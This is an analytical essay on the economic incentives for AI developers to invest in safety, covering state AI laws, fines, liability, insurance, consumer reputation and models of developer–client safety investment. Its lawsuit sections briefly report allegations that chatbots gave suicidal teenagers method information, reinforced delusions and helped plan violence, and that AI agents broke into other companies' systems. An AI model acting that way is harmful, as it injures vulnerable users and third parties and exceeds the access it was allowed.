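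California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they then apply. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

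New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower fines and removed the ban.

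Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, which raise the chance of detection because they take place whether or not anything has gone wrong. Their reliability depends in large part on who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, similarly argues that AI companies could put undue pressure on evaluators they hire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

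No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws so far. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement didn't apply to this model. A law that holds a company to its own promises encourages it to word them ambiguously. SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

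The federal government has made state enforcement less certain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state rules on AI. The order can't repeal state laws, but developers may now expect states to be more cautious. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so the immediate threat is an order to change the product. The White House has chosen a voluntary agreement, which carries no fines.

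### What developers changed

Developers have responded to these laws most clearly by publishing new documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. But Anthropic had published a voluntary safety framework since 2023, and when it endorsed SB 53 it said that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a law can stop a developer from quietly abandoning its existing practices, but the developer's compliance doesn't show that it is spending more than before.

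In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they are meeting their legal duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Developers that follow the safety chapter give the Commission a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. This gives more information to a regulator that can fine them, although Meta has the same legal duties despite not signing.

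SB 53 keeps the incident reports that regulators receive out of public records, and from 2027 California will publish only an anonymised summary. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report problems, and it protects details that attackers could use. However, it gives up the effect that Johnson measured when news of a penalty named the employer.

Employees are another source of information, and what happens to some may affect how much others disclose. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't protect every public disclosure.

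### Comparing a fine with a delay

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion. Suppose it has a new model ready but has not finished the required safety tests. If it estimates a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine for releasing the model anyway, its expected penalty is $150 million.

Finishing the tests would take six weeks. A tenth of the developer's revenue, or $5 billion a year, depends on the new model, so the delay would cost $5 billion × 6/52, or about $580 million. A developer that cares only about money would release the model and risk the fine, because the expected penalty justifies a delay of only about a week and a half. The chance of the maximum fine would have to be nearly 40 percent to justify the full six weeks.

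The fine is much more effective at encouraging safety measures that don't delay the release. If a $20 million testing team could finish the work in time, hiring it would be far cheaper than an expected penalty of $150 million.

The maximum state fines are smaller than the sales this developer would lose from any meaningful delay, as the table shows.

| Law | Maximum fine | Delay that costs the same |
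|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | about 16 weeks |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | about 5 hours |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | less than 2 hours |

A state could find several violations in one release, but fines for even 50 violations under SB 53 would total less than four days of sales from the new model. State laws can still matter because customers, courts and investors may react to a problem that a developer had to disclose.

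The example treats all delayed revenue as lost, which probably overstates the cost of waiting. Many customers would keep paying for the older model until the new one arrived. Running a model also costs money, so the company loses less profit than revenue. If it loses only 25 cents of profit for each dollar of delayed sales, the delay costs about $145 million, and waiting becomes slightly cheaper than risking the fine. Enforcing the same rule against every developer would also reduce the cost of waiting, since customers would have fewer alternatives.

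A possible sales ban changes the result too. Suppose the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and sees a 10 percent chance that the Commission would ban sales of its models there for six months as well as fining it. The ban would cost $5 billion in revenue, which adds $500 million to the expected penalty and brings it to $650 million, more than the cost of the delay.

Other assumptions in the example overstate the fine's deterrent effect. By April 2022, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines under the GDPR worth more than €1.6 billion, according to figures cited by Janßen and colleagues. The average was about €1.5 million, although WhatsApp alone was fined €225 million. Assuming a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine may therefore overstate the developer's risk. New models may also account for more of a developer's revenue than the example assumes, as they do at Anthropic.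 If half of the developer's revenue depended on the new model, a six-week delay would cost $2.9 billion, so even a guaranteed fine of $1.5 billion wouldn't make it wait.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can change the behaviour of companies it doesn't cover. Developers often sell their models to specialists, such as medical software companies, that adapt them for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule for the specialists can make the finished product less safe.

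In one model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. A developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist company sees the result and adds its own work before selling the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

The simplest example splits revenue equally between the developer and the specialist. Each unit of safety or performance in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, so each company gets half a unit. A company's cost is the square of what it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A company that adds x units of safety earns x/2 from them and pays x². Its profit is highest at x = 0.25, where another small improvement would cost as much as it brings in. Both companies therefore add 0.25, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The same calculation gives a performance level of 0.5.

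Suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, and the product is already at 0.5. The developer can now stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist will raise safety from zero to 0.4 by itself and still make a profit overall. The developer gets half the revenue from safety that it didn't pay for. Its revenue falls slightly, but its costs fall by more, so it stops investing and the product's safety drops to 0.4.

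Working through the example for four different rules gives these results.

| Rule | Safety from developer | Safety from specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Developer must reach 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

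In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saves. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer than having no rule, unless meeting it is so expensive that the companies abandon the product.

Rules that apply to both companies can raise safety and make both richer. Without a rule, each company ignores the half of the revenue from its safety work that goes to the other, so both invest too little. They could promise each other to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. With a legal minimum, each company can rely on the other to invest at least that much.

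Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum safety requirement will backfire whenever costs follow this kind of quadratic curve and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. In their simulations, the problem persisted even when the companies negotiated how to split the revenue. It doesn't occur when the rule covers only the developer.

The result depends on the specialist being able to do the safety work that the developer skips. This is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives careless advice, since the specialist can test it and restrict its answers. It is much less plausible for a model that can help someone design a biological weapon, because the specialist may lack the expertise to find the danger or the access to remove it. The analysis also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and always enforces the minimum. If the specialist could ignore the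 rule, the developer couldn't count on the specialist to do the skipped work. This backfire does not occur in Tsoy's model.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for the most capable AI models all apply to the developer itself, so under the model there is little reason to fear that they will backfire in this way. A weak standard is more likely to backfire if it applies only to the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use a frontier model, because the developer could then leave them to do safety work it would otherwise have done itself.

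## Lawsuits and insurance

Courts base damages on the harm a product has done, while legislators cap fines in advance, often at a small fraction of the harm it could do. If everyone injured by a faulty product sues and wins, the company pays for the whole harm. A company that expects this will fix any fault that would cost less to fix than to pay damages for, without an official having to identify those faults.

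To win a lawsuit in the US, victims usually have to prove that the company was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, or that its product was defective. They also have to prove that the negligence or defect caused their injury. Under strict liability, which covers some unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, a company has to pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

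### When courts work better than regulators

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell names four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation. Lawsuits are more attractive when companies know more about the risk than the government does. They also tend to be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation is more attractive when companies couldn't pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

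By these standards, lawsuits work much better for a chatbot's everyday mistakes than for a pandemic engineered with a model's help. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither lawsuits nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally works best because regulators lack information and some companies escape paying for the harm they cause.

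### A company that can't pay for the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies companies and people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could do. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that does $10 trillion of harm, and a safety measure would cut the chance of the accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The measure is worth $10 billion to society, a thousandth of the harm. But the developer can lose only $1 trillion, so the measure is worth just $1 billion to it. If the measure costs $3 billion, a developer that cares only about money will not pay for it.

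This developer has even less financial reason to invest in measures that limit the damage. Cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save it nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the care the court requires owes nothing, even if the accident happens. If the court requires this measure, taking it removes the developer's entire expected loss of $2 billion (2 in 1,000 times $1 trillion), so the developer would pay up to that much for it. This incentive is stronger than under strict liability, but the developer gains nothing from exceeding the court's standard.

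Governments can reduce the problem by making companies buy insurance. Suppose a smaller company with $5 billion in assets could cause $20 billion of harm and can take the same measure. Without insurance, the measure saves the company $5 million in expected losses. An insurer that covers the whole $20 billion should charge at least $40 million, or $20 million if the company takes the measure. The insured company therefore saves $20 million by taking the measure, which is what the measure is worth to society.

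An insurer can charge a company less for taking a safety measure only if it can tell whether the company has taken it. If it can't, the premium stays the same either way, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Requiring insurance can also shut out companies with few assets, including some whose work would benefit society.

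In a 2019 study, Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers did less environmental damage after the rule, but they also produced less, and much of the drilling moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

### What insurers could do for AI

Insurance can make a company careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this. Insurers can charge risky customers higher premiums, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect their operations, or refuse cover until they adopt certain protections. Insurers that cover cyberattacks, for example, often require two-factor authentication. Insurers also pay for research and lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers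 crash-tested cars long before the government did, and later campaigned for compulsory airbags.

Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main problem with frontier developers, although he had expected it to be. He considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much. OpenAI and Anthropic might have struggled when he wrote, although both have grown a great deal since. The conclusion holds only for harm of about this size. Insurance couldn't cover the $10 trillion case, because American property and casualty insurers have only about $1.1 trillion in spare capital between them.

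Trout gives other reasons for developers to neglect catastrophic risks. Developers are competing for market share, and preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. Safety research costs money upfront, and rivals can copy the results. Founders of AI companies tend to be optimists, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. One company's disaster would also damage the reputations of the others. An insurer isn't competing with the developers, and it would have to consider possible disasters to set its premiums.

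Even so, Trout expects insurers to "raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar" where liability depends on negligence. Courts in practice judge a company's care largely by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer therefore wants every customer to meet the usual standard. But if it covers the whole industry, it has little reason to pay for research that would raise the standard, because customers that fell short would then lose more lawsuits. Insurers can also save money by helping customers win in court without making anyone safer. For example, some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about a breach from victims. Strict liability would reduce both problems, because an insurer could lower its payments only by reducing the harm.

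Trout proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for much smaller policies. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, so even a modest discount for good safety work would be worth tens of millions of dollars. He doubts insurers would offer that much cover voluntarily, and he would push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

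The proposal depends on insurers being able to judge the risk. Trout concedes that they would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and that nearly all the expertise is in the AI companies. Insurers could still base premiums on the size of a developer's operations, which might slow the race but wouldn't reward better safety work.

### The example of nuclear power

American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s, partly because they couldn't buy enough insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, directed claims towards them and capped their liability. The government promised to cover losses above the private insurance, up to that cap.

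The operators have since taken over most of the coverage the government provided. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers come to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that. The Japanese government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, so the two layers would cover about 8 percent of the damage from an American accident on that scale.

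Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk of accidents well. According to Trout, a 1981 study of their premiums found that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers' inspectors also rate each plant, and a bad rating raises its premium.

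But nuclear plant operators were already insured when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Since 1975 they had been required to help pay for one another's accidents, but they would owe the money only after a disaster, and Trout notes that they set up an effective system for policing themselves only after the 1979 accident. AI developers that agreed to share the cost of future accidents might delay in the same way, whereas a yearly premium would give them a reason to act sooner.

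Price-Anderson also covered a simpler risk than an AI version would. A reactor stays in one place and inspectors know what a meltdown looks like, whereas an AI model changes every few months and the disaster may depend on a criminal who misuses it. Trout acknowledges that insurers find it harder to reduce losses that involve crime.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Ordinary business insurance policies that don't mention AI probably cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Insurers are now moving to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had already asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Munich Re and several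 startups sell insurance specifically for AI, mostly covering small and medium-sized failures.

Developers have much less cover for catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources disputed the figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times that amount, for copying their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic warns investors in its 2026 prospectus that it may be unable to insure itself adequately.

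An uninsured developer has to pay for its own accidents, which should make it more careful as long as it can afford them. For larger disasters, it has no insurer to act as the outside inspector Trout hopes for. A large developer could insure itself through a subsidiary, but Trout expects the subsidiary to do what its parent wants.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

The clearest test of liability so far concerns teenagers who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Character.AI runs an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. On the same day, Character.AI announced a reminder for users after an hour of chatting and said it was changing its models to show minors less sexual content. Two Texas families sued the company on 9 December, and three days later it announced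 a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, which it released in March 2025.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. On 29 October Character.AI went much further than before, announcing that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations by 25 November. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

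Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about methods, and that OpenAI had cut short the model's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. It announced parental controls on 2 September and introduced them on 29 September. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors.

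States then increased the legal pressure on OpenAI. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave suicidal children instructions, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*. On 12 June, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a group of states, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

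Some suits come from people who never used the product. According to the Miami Herald, families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI knew eight months beforehand that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan the attack and did not warn the police. If they win, developers will have to pay for a kind of harm to third parties that customers have little reason to punish them for.

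### Did the lawsuits change the products?

The companies repeatedly announced safeguards within days of a lawsuit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers three days after the Texas families sued, which is too little time to build one. The company must have started earlier, so the lawsuit can explain the timing of the announcement better than the decision to build the model.

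AI companies faced other pressures at almost the same time. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI, Meta and other companies to stop harming children, in a letter described in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September, and senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in October. The bill came two weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots and one day before Character.AI announced its ban.

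Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. A company being sued has a reason not to credit the lawsuits, although American courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as proof of negligence.

Meta offers a rough comparison. Its internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children until August 2025, when it removed the passage after journalists asked about it. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. Meta faced no suit comparable to Garcia's at the time, so publicity and political pressure were apparently enough to prompt these changes. But Meta had also seen what happened to Character.AI, and Garcia's suit had helped make the subject news.

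Judging by the order of events, lawsuits probably sped up the safeguards and made the dangers harder to ignore. Publicity and the threat of new laws also played a part, and the dates don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show that the safeguards work. The advocacy group Common Sense Media has questioned whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers function as intended, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

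### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lack. Some of the allegations may concern events before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, but the states argue that the new safeguards don't prove the product is safe enough.

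The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim over harm to a whole community. A state can bring these claims without waiting for an injured family to come forward. The sums at stake can also be far larger than the fines in AI safety laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

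The complaints aren't only about chatbots. One calls OpenAI's models "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies' systems, a charge featured in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Such an order would apply before any catastrophe, so it wouldn't matter that OpenAI couldn't pay for the damage. It would also make a state judge a regulator of AI research, with no agency of engineers to check whether OpenAI had met the condition.

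In a 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see an important but secondary role for tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, in governing frontier AI. The cases over minors help explain why it might be important. Families could sue without waiting for a new law, because chat logs recorded what the product had told their children and the companies were rich enough to pay. Tort law might still be secondary because victims of an engineered pandemic might have no record of the model's part in it and no solvent company to sue.

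## Whether customers reward safer products

Customers who lose trust in a company can leave the same day, whereas a lawsuit can take years. If enough customers left careless developers or paid more to careful ones, spending on safety would pay for itself, and developers would invest in it before regulators or courts forced them to.

Customers reward safer products only if they care about the harm, can tell which product is safer, and can switch to it. They care about everyday chatbot failures because they suffer from them directly. An engineered pandemic would also hurt a developer's customers, but hardly more than everyone else, and no single customer could prevent it by switching.

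### When buyers can't see the difference

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can drive good products off the market, using bad second-hand cars, or "lemons", as his example. Suppose half of the AI products on sale are safe and half are not, and buyers can't tell them apart. A safe product costs $100 to supply and is worth $120 to a buyer. An unsafe one costs $60 and is worth $70. Buyers will pay at most the average value, $95, so anyone supplying a safe product loses money and stops. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products are left, they pay no more than $70, although they would have paid up to $120 for a product they knew was safe.

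Akerlof noted that guarantees, licences and brand names can solve the problem. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out in 1981 when a brand name is enough. In their account, buyers discover the quality of a product by using it and never return to a company that has cheated them. A company earns a premium as long as buyers trust it. It could cut quality and keep charging the same price, but only until buyers find out.

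A simplified version of their argument gives the premium that keeps a company honest:

P ≥ S·((1 + r)^T − 1)

Suppose a company can save $100 million a year by neglecting safety until buyers notice, but then loses the extra profit it earned from being trusted. At an interest rate of 10 percent, if buyers notice after a year, an extra profit of $10 million a year is enough to make neglect not worthwhile. If they take ten years, it has to be $159 million a year, and if they never notice, no amount is enough. A company that might not survive its next funding round cares less about future profits, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

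Buyers might take a few days to learn that a chatbot gives wrong answers. If a model could help someone build a weapon, they may not find out until somebody tries, and by then the company may have no future profits left to lose.

Journalists can help customers learn sooner which products are safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who choose whether to build safe products and users who can pay for news about them. Suppose every user follows an outlet that judges a developer correctly with probability q. A developer earns B when a user adopts its product and has to spend C to make the product safe. Making it safe is then the better choice if (2q − 1)·B is larger than C. If B is $100, it is worth spending up to $80 on safety when the outlet is right 90 percent of the time, but only up to $20 when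 it is right 60 percent of the time.

In the simulations, safe development also collapsed when reliable news cost users too much. The payoffs imply that once nearly every product is safe, a user does better by ignoring the news and adopting every product. If enough users do that, cutting corners becomes profitable again.

### What happens after a plane crash

Airline accidents are highly visible safety failures, and passengers on many routes can choose another airline. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after crashes with the demand they would otherwise have expected. They found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978. After deregulation, they found weak evidence of a temporary loss in demand, worth about 15 percent of one month's revenue, or some $40 million for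 an average-sized jet airline.

Insurers paid most of the direct costs of an accident, so the main penalty left for the airline was lost business. Investors evidently didn't expect that penalty to be severe. After an accident, the airline's stock-market value fell by $4.5 million on average, which Borenstein and Zimmerman call quite small compared with the total cost to society. Even at $1 million per life, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society more than 20 times as much.

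Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline stocks after accidents but doubted that these give airlines a direct reason to improve safety. They attributed the movements to investors using airline stocks as short-term investments. The economist Ian Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality of a flight.

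Passengers may have good reason to react so little. Crashes are so rare that a single one reveals little about which airline is safest, and people may trust the regulator to ground a dangerous airline. The weak reaction suggests that customers add only a little to the incentive that regulation already provides, but it doesn't prove that they would tolerate a careless airline in an unregulated market.

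### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Economists estimate the reputational penalty for misconduct from how far a company's shares fall, relative to the wider market, when the news breaks. If the company loses $100 million in value and will have to pay $60 million in fines, damages and repairs, the remaining $40 million is the reputational penalty. Investors presumably expect customers to leave, or lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

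In 2008 Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large, excluding the part of the fall in share price that corrected earlier overvaluation.

Polluters suffered much smaller reputational losses. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. Its sample had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with known fines for 148 of them, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result.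 In newer data, share prices fell less, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant. Companies in the Toxics Release Inventory also lost market value when their emissions became public, but investors may simply have been expecting lawsuits and cleanup costs.

The obvious explanation is that a polluter harms its neighbours, who often aren't its customers. Someone who buys paper gets the same paper whether or not the mill has poisoned a river. But fraud and pollution also differ in other ways. Accounting fraud harms investors, who also set the share price, and a company that has lied about its accounts will find it harder to borrow.

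In 2017, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties that British regulators imposed on financial companies. Reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines, but they occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. All the companies were subject to British financial rules, so differences between industries are unlikely to explain the result.

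If AI buyers behave the same way, a developer whose chatbot leaks a client's files should expect a heavy reputational penalty. A developer whose model helps a criminal break into a hospital might face little beyond legal penalties, unless its own customers start to worry that they could be attacked too.

### How a radiation scare made scanners safer

Customers have changed what an industry invents in at least one case. In October 2009 it emerged that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in brain scans. Staff had incorrectly set up a CT scanner, which combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation over the next two years.

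Doctors and patients noticed the radiation risk from CT scans. In a 2002 survey, 3 percent of patients thought that this radiation could raise the lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25 percent in a different survey in 2010.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used patents to measure how manufacturers responded. They compared patent applications from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories related to reducing radiation risk with those in 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of machine. After the scare, each safety category gained 1.78 more applications a year than the other categories, an increase of about 110 percent over what they would have expected without the scare.

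Manufacturers may have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would exaggerate the difference. The increase was 56 to 87 percent when compared with patents on equipment that uses no radiation, or on medical implants. It was still 36 percent compared with implants after excluding companies with patents in both groups, though this estimate is less certain.

Hospitals' behaviour suggests they were willing to pay for safety. They carried out fewer procedures with high doses of radiation, but became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Some of the new technology was simple, such as warnings when a dose was unusually high. Other changes required manufacturers to replace the method that had dominated CT for 30 years with a long-neglected way of reconstructing images, despite considerable losses in speed and picture quality.

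All the conditions for trust to be profitable were in place. Patients feared for their own safety, and hospitals could compare the doses of different machines and buy new ones. The response also went beyond the companies involved in the accidents. In the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, large established manufacturers responded more strongly with new products than small ones did, so a safety scare may strengthen the companies that already lead a market.

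Manufacturers had to satisfy regulators as well as customers, even though the FDA concluded that the scanners had met its rules. The FDA investigated the accidents, sent suggested improvements to the manufacturers' trade association and took longer to approve new radiation equipment. At a hearing, Congress discussed a bill to require certification for the machines' operators, but the bill never became law.

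The scare would probably have had a different effect if manufacturers had not known how to lower the dose. Galasso and Luo argue that fear increases innovation overall when much safer products are technically possible, and can reduce it when products are already nearly as safe as they can be made. A developer can often fix a chatbot that gives careless medical advice, but if customers became afraid of a problem nobody knew how to fix, they might just use less AI.

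### When the customer is another company

Developers also sell models to businesses that build them into their own products. If one of these products fails, the public may blame the business whose name is on it, so the developer has an incentive to prevent failures only if its clients pay it to. Tsoy analyzes when clients will pay for this.

The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. Several competing firms then negotiate fees with it, decide how much safety training of their own to add, and finally choose how much to sell. Each unit that a firm sells costs it

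a + h/(F + P^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and h determines how much accidents add. P is the number of safety-training examples the developer has paid for, and F is the number the firm adds itself. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and makes the developer's examples less valuable, because they aren't tailored to the firm's business. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents become rarer with more training.

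If both exponents are 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer count as only 100 of the firm's own, and accidents add h/10 to the cost of each unit. If the firm adds 300 examples of its own, the total in the brackets rises to 400 and accidents add h/20 per unit.

Each firm has a target for the total in the brackets and supplies whatever the developer doesn't. If the target is 400 and the developer raises its contribution from 100 to 200, the firm cuts its own from 300 to 200 and the product is no safer. The developer makes the product safer only when its own contribution exceeds the target. That is most likely when it has many clients, since all of them benefit from the same training.

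Competition between the firms raises their target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A firm that has fewer accidents can sell more, but it takes some of those customers from its rivals, which is no gain for the industry. For five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, with β set to 1, the formulas give a target about 50 percent above the level that maximises industry profit.

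The extra safety isn't necessarily wasteful. In the same example, the target is still about 3 percent too low once customers' benefit from cheaper and more plentiful products is included, even without counting the harm they suffer in accidents. But more competition doesn't always make products safer. Adding firms lowers each one's target, because a firm with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents.

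The developer has weaker incentives because it pays for its safety work before the firms negotiate their fees, and by then they have no reason to reimburse it in full. If the firms pay a flat subscription and split the gains equally with the developer, the developer collects 50 cents of every dollar its safety work saves them. When ρ is 0.5, it buys only a quarter of the examples that would maximise everyone's combined profit, as long as the firms still do some of the training themselves.

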